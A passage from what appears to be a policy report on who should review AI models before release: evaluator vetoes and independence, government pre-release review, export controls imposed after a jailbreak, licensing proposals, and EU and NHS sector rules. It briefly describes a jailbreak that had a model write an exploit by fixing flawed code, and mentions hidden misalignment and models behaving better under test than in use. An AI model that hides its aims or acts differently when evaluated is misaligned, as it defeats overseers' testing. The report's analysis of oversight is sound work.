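Supporters of a veto can point out that an evaluator earns nothing from a release, while the developer's executives have a strong incentive to read ambiguous evidence favourably. A veto would also make it harder for the developer to ignore an unwelcome finding because the launch date is near.

An evaluator with no sales motive can still depend on the developer. A commercial auditor may want next year's contract, and a nonprofit may want to keep its access, so either might hesitate to use a veto. A veto that the developer grants by contract is also weak if the developer can cancel it at any time, including when the evaluator is about to use it.

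Opponents of a veto for evaluators argue that an evaluator loses nothing by delaying a release needlessly. Such delays could be common. Suppose 5 of every 100 planned releases are dangerous, and an evaluator blocks 80% of those but also 10% of the safe ones. It would block four dangerous releases and nine or ten safe ones, so about 70% of its vetoes would be mistakes.

Those vetoes could still be worthwhile if a dangerous release did far more harm than a delay. The developer doesn't bear most of that harm either, so the objection about who bears the consequences applies to both sides. The example is a better argument for starting with a short delay, which gives everyone time to find out whether the alarm is false.

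Evaluators' tests are also narrow. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run on Zero Energy, but *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the private evaluator Irregular, reports that the model solved 39% of the "Hard" challenges in one set and none of the "Elite" ones. Both results can be correct, since the tests measure different things. Neither would justify giving an evaluator general power to decide whether the model is safe. An evaluator could instead hold a veto limited to the question it tested, with a pass mark that the evaluator and developer agreed on beforehand.

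That solution requires a reliable test, and for some risks there isn't one. Cotra argues that it is premature to talk of "auditing" the risk of losing control of AI, because there are no settled methods for measuring it. An evaluator's veto would therefore rest largely on judgement. But the developer's decision to go ahead rests on the same unsettled methods, so the lack of good tests is no reason to trust the developer more.

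The shortage of qualified evaluators is harder to answer. If only two or three organisations can test a risk properly and each release needs their consent, one busy team can delay releases across the industry. Developers would also be tempted to look for a less demanding evaluator. A deadline for evaluations helps with the delays, as long as developers can't use up the time by withholding access.

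Giving outside evaluators a veto seems reasonable where the test is well understood, such as checking whether a discharge assistant reproduces the drug allergies in a patient's record. For questions like hidden misalignment, it seems better for now to give them the right to a written answer and a short delay, because the developer then has to respond to the finding without one disputed judgement being final.

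### Who chooses, pays and accredits the evaluator

Evaluators need enough independence to use whatever power they have. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. METR is fairly independent financially. It relies on donations and accepts no payment for its assessments, although companies have given it access to their models and free use of them, as METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* discloses.

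Evaluators' dependence on developers for access is more serious. An evaluator that annoys the developer of a closed model may not get early access to the next version. METR's page lists 15 evaluation reports, and 12 of them describe partnerships with the developer. The other three cover the Chinese DeepSeek and Qwen models, whose weights anyone can download.

SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of them. SE Gyges doubts that METR could meet the independence rules for accountants, which would generally treat having lived with or dated the people one audits as a conflict.

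METR has published criticism of Anthropic's reports, which is evidence that these ties have not silenced it, but doesn't show that it would be as frank if its finding could prevent a launch. SE Gyges wrote in September, before Anthropic announced the new terms, but the central problem remains because Anthropic still grants the access.

The White House accord commits six companies to hiring outside auditors or evaluators. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define who qualifies, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. For example, one company could hire a firm that had helped design the controls under review, or agree on a scope that left out the main risks.

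Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI assurance and would probably gain business from stricter rules on who may do this work. The criticism of the accord is still sound, because the missing definitions are a problem no matter who points them out. Desai's remedies deserve more scrutiny. Disclosing commercial relationships and stating the limits of each audit would help readers and take little effort. But accreditation could keep out capable newcomers, and someone has to decide who accredits the auditors.

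Accreditation makes most sense for evaluators who check whether a company follows its own procedures, such as limits on who can copy the model or a requirement that a filter run on all traffic. Auditors have long experience with such controls. Accreditation is much less useful for evaluators who judge whether a model has hidden aims, because an accrediting body can't certify competence in a method that nobody has established. A company may need a different evaluator for each job, and a certificate covering its procedures should not count as evidence about hidden aims.

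The hospital group could arrange its own evaluation more simply. The group and the developer would agree on three evaluators, and the group would pick one. The group and the developer would split the fee and pay it whatever the result. The developer would have five working days to review the draft. It could correct factual errors or ask the evaluator to remove secrets, but it could not change a conclusion. The evaluator would give the hospital group a record of every change.

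### A report that decision-makers can use

The person who signs a release or an acceptance may have an hour to read the evaluator's report. A single page should therefore contain everything that could affect the decision. For the discharge assistant, it might look like this:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Question asked | How often does the assistant leave out a drug allergy that is in the patient's record? |
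| Version tested | Version 1.0, with the hospital's prompts and pharmacy connection, 10–21 May 2027 |
| Access | Safeguards on and off; list of training records; no access to the original developer's training data |
| Result | 3 omissions in 300 drafts for patients with allergies, or 1%; the true rate is probably between 0.2% and 2.9% |
| Pattern | In all three cases, the allergy appeared only in a scanned letter |
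| What the evaluator did not test | Whether doctors notice the omission; very long records; later versions |
| Independence | Hospital and developer split the fee; developer corrected one date in the draft; no redactions |
| Recommendation | Delay until the assistant reads scanned letters or warns the doctor that it has not |
| What would have changed it | No omissions in 300 drafts, or a working warning to the doctor with every omission |

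The range in the result matters as much as the 1%. If the hospital has 40,000 patients with allergies a year, the range could mean about 80 to 1,200 omissions. The developer can see from the pattern what to fix, and the medical director can see from the untested items which risks they would be accepting without evidence if they signed.

The evaluator should write the last line before testing starts. Otherwise it is easy to decide afterwards that three omissions are acceptable, or that even one would have been too many. The line also lets the developer challenge the recommendation fairly, by adding the warning and asking the evaluator to test again on new records.

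## Government review of a model before release

Outside evaluators mostly test models at the developer's invitation, whereas a government can make a developer cooperate and can stop a release that the developer and its clients both want. Governments have rarely used these powers, but in June 2026 a US government order led Anthropic to withdraw two models three days after their release.

### Approval, notice and restriction

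*Approval before release* bars a developer from releasing a model until an authority agrees. Most countries regulate new medicines this way. A duty of *notice and access* is weaker. The developer must tell officials about the model and let them test it, but can release it whatever they find. A *power to restrict* lets an authority limit or withdraw a model that is already available. The choice matters most when officials are slow or unsure, because a model that needs approval stays unreleased until they decide, while under the other rules the developer can release it in the meantime.

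Neither the EU nor the United States has a law that requires approval for general-purpose models.

| Rules | In force | Before release | After release |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | Developer notifies the Commission of the most powerful models and reduces their risks | Commission can test a model, require its withdrawal and fine the developer |
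| California's SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Developer publishes a safety framework and a report on each new model | Developer reports serious incidents; state can seek fines |
| New York's RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Similar to California | Similar to California, with faster incident reports |
| US Executive Order 14409 | Since June 2026 | Developer may give the government up to 30 days' access | No new power, but agencies keep those they have under other laws |

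The EU presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that level, or of learning that it will. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks and protect it against theft, but doesn't need permission to release the model. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

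The EU rules also require the original developer to give documentation to anyone who builds the model into a product. The developer adapting the model for the hospital could use this requirement to get some of the evidence it lacks. It would rarely take on the original developer's duties. The Commission's guidelines suggest that a company takes on those duties when it modifies a model using more than a third of the original training compute, which is far more than a discharge assistant needs.

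California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for assessing catastrophic risks, follow it, and publish a report on each new frontier model by the time of release. The state can seek up to $1 million per violation, but it can't stop a release. A developer with a weak framework can therefore comply with the law and still release a dangerous model.

New York's legislature passed a bill that banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that dropped the ban and brought the act close to SB 53. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

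### What Executive Order 14409 provides

President Trump signed the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) on 2 June 2026. It covers only one danger of new models, their "advanced cyber capabilities", so it would not apply to a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking.

The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The process for measuring capability is classified, and agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate". A developer can ask whether its model is covered but may be unable to check the answer.

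The order directs agencies to design a voluntary framework for covered models. A developer can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it to "other trusted partners", which the government and the developer choose together. The partners get early access so that they can find and fix weaknesses in their own systems before attackers have the model.

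The 30 days therefore end when the partners get access, which may be well before the public does. The order doesn't limit how long the partner stage can last. For GPT-5.6 it took 13 days. If a developer used the full 30 days and then a 13-day partner stage, a client could wait about six weeks.

Under the order, agencies should help organisations such as rural hospitals obtain cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. The hospital group might qualify for early access on similar grounds. That access would be for defending its network and would not show that the model can summarise a patient's stay.

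Section 3 ends with a clause stating that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The clause only stops agencies from citing section 3 as their authority for such a requirement. It does not stop them from imposing one under other laws, since section 5 preserves whatever powers they have under those laws.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that under a voluntary scheme, major developers may decline to take part, the threshold may be too narrow, or the review may be too short to find the risks.

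### The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June, a week after the order, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners working on cyber defence.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. It required a licence before any foreign national, including those employed by Anthropic, could use either model inside or outside the United States. Gizmodo reported that the company had less than 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

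Commerce acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a *jailbreak*, a way around a model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the technique as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Fable identified several vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company repeated the work with less capable models. Several found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including the small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit.

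The government took the jailbreak more seriously. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) relays an account from David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model and that Anthropic refused. Sacks said the jailbreak made a "cyber weapon" operable. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, told a House committee that the decision rested on an evaluation of the risks. When pressed on who did the analysis, Kessler pointed to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to S&P Global (2026).

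Anthropic's comparison is good evidence that the reported jailbreak gave attackers little they couldn't already get. It doesn't show whether a more determined attacker could have used the same jailbreak to get more out of Fable. Anthropic also says that CAISI tested Fable's old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the department's own testers thought well of safeguards that the department had treated as inadequate, though they may have reached that view only after the letter.

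Commerce lifted the controls in two stages. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos again, as Reddie (2026) reports in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls, and Fable returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to powerful models and their safeguards, faster warnings about jailbreaks, and computing power for joint research.

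If the hospital's assistant had run on Fable, it would have stopped working on a Friday evening, and doctors would have written about 9,900 summaries without it in the 18 days before the controls ended. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, remained available, but the hospital would first have had to test the assistant with it.

Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that a restriction based on nationality can also cover foreign employees who reach the model indirectly through their company's software. If users had been sorted by nationality, a US hospital with an assistant built on the model might have had to block it for a doctor on a work visa but not for an American colleague.

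When the new classifier blocks a request to Fable, Anthropic notifies the user and sends the request to Opus 4.8 instead. A client that has approved only Fable should decide in advance whether it accepts answers from Opus 4.8.

### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

While Fable was offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI agreed, and about 20 companies received a preview on 26 June.

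OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that the government was approving access "customer by customer", according to Quartz (2026). Publicly, OpenAI said only that it had told the government which partners were taking part. It added that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from users.

CAISI carried out further tests, and OpenAI met with officials. On 7 July the company announced a public launch for 9 July, after the administration had approved it, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The delay was short, but clients outside the first 20 could not have known that beforehand, because OpenAI had promised general access only "in the coming weeks".

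The White House says it finished the voluntary framework on 1 August, the order's deadline, but has not published it. On 1 September the campaign group Protect Democracy sued four federal offices to obtain information about the framework, the companies taking part and the legal authority behind it. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) describes the framework as applying to certain models whose code is not public. If that is right, the framework leaves out openly available models, which are the hardest to withdraw once people have copies.

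The US has also asked to test new models before the UK's AI Security Institute does. This may or may not be why the institute had little time with GPT-6.2 Astra before the model launched.

### Is this licensing in practice?

In a licensing system, a developer needs permission to act, and an authority can punish anyone who acts without it. The June letter created a literal licence requirement, but only for two models that Anthropic had already released. OpenAI had no legal duty to wait for clearance. The disagreement is about whether a developer could safely have refused.

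The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the government now decides which standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when everyone else gets it, although no single step amounts to licensing. It says OpenAI certainly took note of what had happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier.

That inference is plausible but unproven. OpenAI may have wanted good relations with the government, or thought that defenders needed a head start. Officials' statements are better evidence. Lutnick wrote that the department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. According to S&P Global, Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told the House committee that BIS could act "to limit the dissemination of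 the models" of any developer that stayed outside the order's pathway, which makes it hard to call the pathway voluntary.

In the order, the government denies creating any licensing requirement. Kessler distinguished the letter to Anthropic from the ordinary licensing process, which involves several departments. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI described its own arrangement as voluntary. According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans to impose similar controls on other models with comparable cyber abilities.

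That last point makes the system look less like licensing but also less fair. If Fable was dangerous enough to withdraw and other models could do the same things, the government should have restricted those too or explained the difference. The administration was already in a legal fight with Anthropic over the company's refusal to permit every lawful military use, and Defense Secretary Hegseth publicly celebrated the controls as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop the company. This doesn't prove that Commerce acted out of hostility, but a published standard would have made that suspicion much easier to answer.

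The licensing claim seems right only for the most capable American models with strong cyber abilities. A developer with such a model now has good reason to wait for clearance, whatever the order requires. A company adapting an older model for hospital use doesn't need permission under the order.

### What a refused developer or client can do

In ordinary licensing, the law usually specifies what applicants must submit, when they can expect an answer and how they can appeal. The US arrangement has the force of a licence but lacks most of these protections.

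| | Developer | Client |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons | June letter cited legal provisions but gave no details of the security concern | No right to any |
| Deadline | None for lifting the controls | None |
| Appeal | None in the letter that lifted the controls; a lawsuit is possible | A lawsuit is possible |

Section 5 of the order rules out any right that a company could enforce in court. The letter that lifted the controls offers companies little protection either. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) points out that Commerce kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments, but did not define what would count as either. The letter guarantees no notice, hearing or appeal. It also gives no protection to clients, who had no say when the controls were imposed or lifted.

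Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the Commerce Department has typically used such private letters to tell chip exporters that they need a licence to deal with particular buyers. A letter barring every foreign national from a product was unprecedented.

The letter's lawfulness depends partly on what counts as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that someone who sends Fable a question receives only an answer, not the model itself. BIS has treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules, and has said that potential access to a technology doesn't count as a release of that technology. The letter also cited a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries, although the letter itself applied to foreigners from every country.

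Commerce could reply that foreign laboratories can copy much of a model's ability by training their own models on its answers. The essay rejects this argument because the rules don't treat finished software as a release of its source code, even if someone could reconstruct the code with enough work. Rozenshtein, however, calls the legal basis plausible, since some answers might themselves be controlled technical information. But in January the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought existing law didn't clearly cover it.

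No court settled the question. Legion LegalTech, a Californian legal software company, asked a federal court on 23 June to cancel the order, The Next Web (2026) reported. It dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Spencer Fane represented Legion, so the firm's criticism of the letter is one side's view, although the missing protections are a matter of record.

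A lawsuit is a poor remedy for a client. The hospital would need lawyers and a judge within days, and the government could end the case by lifting the controls. The Export Control Reform Act also exempts decisions made under it from the statute that people normally use to challenge federal agencies, so there are fewer grounds to sue.

EU law handles the same problem better. Before the Commission makes a developer restrict a model, it must normally give the developer its reasons and at least ten working days to reply. In an emergency, it can impose the restriction first but must hear the developer afterwards.

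Several critics of the June letter accept that a government should sometimes be able to stop a release. Anthropic supports letting the government block unsafe models under a law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The Center for American Progress says the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions subject to disclosure and court review. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that usually opposes regulation, says the episode strengthens the case for Congress to pass a framework.

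Officials would still need a standard for deciding when a jailbreak is serious enough to act on. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it needs and how easy it is to find. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on the first two. It would probably score higher on the other two, since asking a model to fix flawed code takes little skill. The combined score could depend heavily on how the four criteria are weighted, and a regulator shouldn't let the companies it regulates choose the weights.

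### Drug-style approval for frontier models

If Congress wrote a licensing law, the obvious precedent would be the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves new medicines in the United States. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus recommended an "FDA-like regulatory regime for AI" to Congress in 2023. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) examines what makes the FDA's system work and whether the same conditions hold for the most advanced AI models.

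*Approval regulation* is a system in which the regulator requires tests and then uses the results to decide whether the company may take the next step. The tests and the power to refuse approval strengthen each other. A company tests more thoroughly than it otherwise would because it has to satisfy a regulator with a higher standard than its own. The regulator can insist on particular methods because the company needs its approval. A drug company that hopes to sell new drugs for decades also has good reason not to mislead the agency that will judge them.

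Most of the cost of drug approval comes from the trials, not from the wait for regulators that developers often complain about. A government that let officials veto a model's release without requiring good tests would leave out much of what makes drug approval useful.

Carpenter and Ezell list the conditions that support drug approval. The main ones look like this:

| Condition | Medicines | Frontier AI models |
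|---|---|---|
| A definable product | A particular molecule | Further training, new tools or different safeguards can change the risk |
| Identifiable companies | A sponsor submits the evidence | A few leading developers, but many firms that adapt and deploy their models |
| Measurable risks | Known harms, such as liver damage, in large trials | Some harms have no agreed probability, and nobody has imagined others |
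| Visible testing | The regulator knows about the trials and sees the results | Developers test in private, and their records are often incomplete |
| Visible development | Selling an unapproved drug widely without detection is difficult | A laboratory could train a model quietly, at home or abroad |

It is hard to define which product a government approval covers. Fable and Mythos, for example, are one trained network with two sets of safeguards, and a new classifier changed Fable again within three weeks. Requiring approval for every such change would force developers to delay urgent security fixes, but if no changes required it, the approved version would soon no longer be the one in use.

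Measuring the risk is harder still, because nobody can count catastrophes the way a drug trial counts side effects. If a drug damages the liver of one patient in 1,000, a trial with 3,000 patients should produce about three cases, and doctors know what to look for. AI developers instead ask experts to attack the model and look for dangerous behaviour, a method that Carpenter and Ezell compare to bank stress tests. Regulators ran such tests before the 2008 financial crisis, but did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. A model may also behave better during a test than in real use, a problem that drug trials don't have.

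Enforcement requires staff and access. US agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and no comparable workforce oversees AI developers. Even the FDA has trouble getting companies to finish the studies they promise. Five years after approval, companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to do further studies on drugs approved in 2008. A government that approves models on condition of later testing should expect the same problem.

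A model can cause harm before its release, unlike a failed drug left on a shelf. Someone could steal the model, or it could do damage during a test, as in the Hugging Face break-in. To address these risks, approval would have to come well before release, perhaps before a large training run.

Carpenter and Ezell conclude that the biggest obstacles to government approval of AI are the difficulty of enforcing the rules and the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk. They note that these conditions may improve, and they don't claim that approval is impossible.

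### The replies of those who favour licensing

Supporters of licensing have a fairly good answer to the objection that it would be hard to enforce. Training a leading model takes enormous computing power, so only a few companies can do it, and the firms that supply that power can often see it happening. Carpenter and Ezell accept that having a small number of large developers would make approval more workable. Cheaper training would weaken this answer, because smaller laboratories could then build equally capable models.

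The reply on measurement is stronger for some dangers than for others. Testers have learned to measure cyber abilities much better since Carpenter and Ezell wrote. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the UK institute's simulated network in all 12 attempts, a concrete result that a regulator could judge. No comparable test exists for hidden misalignment, and METR found even Anthropic's extensive evidence far from adequate to rule it out.

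Supporters can also argue that poor measurement is a reason to wait. If nobody can tell how dangerous a model is, the developer should have to find out before millions of people use it. Opponents reply that no test can rule out a harm nobody has imagined, so a regulator who demanded such proof would never approve anything. Much of the dispute is about who should bear the burden of proof when the evidence is inconclusive. An authority could reasonably put it on the developer for serious dangers that can be tested for, such as a model's ability to attack computer networks, but requiring developers to prove that a model is safe in general would amount to a ban.

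US drug regulation began with light rules. A 1906 law let the government inspect drugs and remove them from the market, but regulators didn't review drugs before sale until the 1930s or require proof that they worked until 1962. Several of these changes followed crises. Some would prefer to start with lighter rules for AI too and learn from them, but Carpenter and Ezell see danger in repeating this history because the worst harms from AI may be hard to recover from. That is a good reason to build the testing agencies now, even if Congress doesn't yet give them a veto.

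Foreign models limit what any national licence can do. The Chinese model Kimi K2.7 was among those that reproduced the results in Amazon's report, and a US licensing office could not have stopped its release in China. Carpenter and Ezell think international coordination would matter far more for AI than it does for medicines. Weaker foreign rules can become stricter, as they did in Europe, where drug regulators once asked for less evidence than the FDA but gradually moved towards the American standard.

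## Sector rules for the finished system

A model that a government has cleared for release can still be illegal to sell as part of a medical product. Officials who review a model before release look for dangers such as new kinds of cyberattack. Medical, financial and public-sector rules protect the patient, borrower or citizen whose case the system handles, so they apply to the whole system and its intended use. The original developer can't get approval under these rules in advance because it doesn't know what others will build on its model. Whoever turns the model into a product for a regulated use normally has to seek approval. In the hospital example, that is the adapting developer, but the duty can pass to the hospital group.

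### Providers and deployers in the EU

Most duties in the AI Act concern *high-risk* systems. A system is high-risk if it is a product, or the safety component of a product, that EU product law requires an outside body to check. Many medical devices meet this test. A system is normally also high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III of the Act, which includes credit scoring, hiring, eligibility for public benefits and the triage of emergency patients.

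Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the Act marked with this year's amendments, shows how the Act divides the work on a high-risk system.

| Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|
| Assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life | Follow the provider's instructions for use |
| Check the quality of training and test data | Check that the data it feeds in is relevant |
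| Design the system so that people can oversee it | Give the oversight to trained and competent people |
| Write the technical documentation | Keep the system's logs for at least six months |
| Assess conformity, sign a declaration and add the CE mark | In some public bodies, banks and insurers, assess the effects on people's rights before first use |
| Correct or withdraw a system that doesn't comply | Stop using a system that may be dangerous and report it |

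These duties were due to start in August 2026 for the uses listed in Annex III and in August 2027 for regulated products such as medical devices. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028. One reason was the lack of *harmonised standards*, official technical standards that a provider can follow to be presumed compliant with the law. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note last updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, only in October 2026.

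A system already lawfully on the market when the duties start has to meet them only if its design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities, however, must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. If the hospital group were private and in the EU, an assistant delivered in June 2027 could therefore run for years without meeting the high-risk rules. If the group wanted any of the protections in those rules, it would have to write them into the order.

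### When the client becomes the provider

A client takes over the provider's duties for a high-risk system if it puts its own name on the system or modifies it substantially. A modification is substantial if the provider's original assessment did not foresee it and it affects compliance or changes the intended purpose. The client also becomes the provider if it gives a high-risk purpose to a system that was not high-risk.

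If a hospital buys an ordinary drafting tool and its emergency department starts using it to rank waiting patients by urgency, the hospital becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even if nobody has changed the code, because emergency triage is on the Annex III list. Putting the hospital's logo on a high-risk product has the same effect, but in that case the hospital and the supplier can agree in their contract to divide the duties differently. A hospital that only wants its logo on the screen has reason to get that agreement first.

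A company that builds a system on someone else's general-purpose model is the provider of that system from the start. The original developer remains the provider of the model, with separate duties under the Act, unless the company retrains the model on a very large scale. The company therefore can't answer a question about its system by pointing to the original developer's compliance.

The 2026 amendment clarified what a first provider must do for a client that takes over its role. The first provider must supply enough technical documentation to assess compliance, describe known limitations and ways the system fails, and give access for testing. It has none of these duties if it has clearly specified that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one.

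That exception is fair to a supplier whose customer ignores a warning. But one sentence in the standard terms may be enough to invoke it, and any supplier that dislikes sharing documents has a reason to add that sentence. The hospital with the triage tool would then have to give the authorities documentation on a system it did not build, and the supplier would not have to help.

### When the provider checks itself

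For most Annex III uses, including credit scoring and hiring, the provider assesses its own system and doesn't need an outside body to agree. For biometric identification and similar uses, providers may assess their own systems only if they have fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's own specifications.

A regulated product follows the procedure in its own product law, with the AI requirements added. Some product laws let a manufacturer skip an outside check if it follows harmonised standards. Under the amendment, the manufacturer of a high-risk AI product may do this only if harmonised standards or common specifications also cover all the Act's requirements for the system. Only one standard has been published so far, so manufacturers cannot yet use this option. It would rarely help with medical software, because EU device law requires a *notified body*, a private organisation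 designated by a national authority, to check everything above the lowest risk class.

A notified body can refuse a certificate, and the provider then can't lawfully sell the product. Providers assess some systems themselves, such as credit scorers, and no outside body can block these before they are sold, though a client can decline to buy one. A national authority can order a non-compliant system off the market, but by then a bank may have used it to score thousands of applicants.

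There may also be too few notified bodies. Those that already check medical devices can temporarily check the AI requirements as well, but they must apply for a full designation by 28 January 2028, about six months before the device rules start. If the designations are slow, developers may have to wait for a body that is allowed to assess their devices. A client that orders a high-risk device for late 2028 should ask which notified body has agreed to assess it.

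### Two safety cases in the NHS

England's health service requires separate safety cases from the manufacturer of a health IT system and the organisation that deploys it. Under the standard DCB0129, the manufacturer keeps a log of hazards and writes a clinical safety case report for the product. Under DCB0160, the deploying organisation does the same for its own wards, staff and other software. Each must appoint a clinical safety officer, a clinician with training in digital risk.

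The manufacturer can reuse its safety case for every customer, but each hospital needs its own. For the discharge assistant, the manufacturer would explain how it tests for missing allergies, and the hospital would explain what happens when the pharmacy connection fails on a Saturday night or when a locum doctor who has never seen the assistant has to sign its drafts.

The current versions date from 2018 and still apply. NHS England calls the standards mandatory, but its *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* explains that health bodies have a legal duty only to "have regard to" them. This is weaker than a duty to comply, because an organisation can depart from a standard if it has properly considered it and has a good reason. Changes to the law in July 2025 and February 2026 allow stricter standards that can also bind IT suppliers directly, and NHS England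 will probably use these powers when it revises both standards. It consulted on the revision until 11 September 2026. Focus groups for the review named AI governance as one of the critical gaps.

No authority issues a pass or a fail. NHS England's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards* says a technology must meet the standards before an organisation adopts it, so the hospital has to refuse one that doesn't. At RDaSH, an NHS trust in northern England, the chief executive or the director of health informatics authorises deployment and accepts the remaining clinical risk for the organisation. A safety officer who won't approve the safety case can leave that executive without the document the standard requires, but the executive makes the final decision.

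Hospitals seem to use this power rarely. For *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards* (2025), Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues sent freedom of information requests to 239 NHS organisations. Of the deployed technologies for which they got assurance data, 17.3% had both safety cases and 70.1% had neither. A product without a safety case may still be safe, but the hospital has no recorded reason to think so. Nobody monitors compliance centrally, so a hospital that skips the work is unlikely to hear about it until something goes wrong.

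A follow-up analysis suggests there are too few people to do the work. According to BMJ Group's *Due to lack of safety architecture to support envisaged digital transformation*, NHS trusts had on average the equivalent of 1.3 full-time safety officers. Trusts in the original survey had an average of 107 technologies each. If a full-time officer works 220 days a year, each technology gets under three days of an officer's time a year, including the electronic patient record that the whole hospital relies on. The real figure is probably lower, because many officers do this work on top of another job.

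Splitting the safety case between the supplier and the hospital still seems right, because neither could write the other's half. But a hospital safety officer who has three days to write one will mostly copy from the supplier's report, so the two will effectively be signing the same safety case. The hospital group should budget for its safety officer's time before it orders the assistant.

### Is the discharge assistant a medical device?

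In Great Britain, software is a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosis or treatment. The closest official guidance is *Ambient voice technology enabled products*, issued in July 2026 by the MHRA, the UK's medicines and devices regulator, for tools that listen to a consultation and write it up. The trade magazine National Health Executive reports that tools which only transcribe, summarise clinical conversations, draft letters or suggest codes are not devices, provided a health professional reviews the output. NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* says that products intended to support diagnosis, treatment or automated clinical actions are devices.

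The discharge assistant works from written records, so this guidance doesn't strictly cover it. A reasonable reading by analogy would be:

| What the assistant does | Probably a device? |
|---|---|
| Condenses the record into a draft that a doctor corrects and signs | No |
| Tells the doctor that it could not read a scanned letter | No |
| Warns that a prescribed drug conflicts with an allergy | Yes |
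| Suggests a diagnosis or a new dose | Yes |
| Orders a follow-up test without asking anyone | Yes |

The assistant in the hospital's order is therefore probably not a medical device. The order excludes dose suggestions and requires a doctor's signature on every summary, and both terms affect the assistant's legal status as well as its safety. If the developer's brochure promised that the assistant "catches prescribing errors", the regulator could treat that as evidence of a medical purpose.

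The rules can discourage safety features such as the allergy warning. Warning the doctor about a conflict would probably protect patients, but it resembles the drug interaction checkers that Shahidipour cites as an example of medical device software, so a developer that wants to avoid device regulation may leave the warning out. The hospital should ask which features the developer dropped for this reason, since it may prefer to pay for the regulated version.

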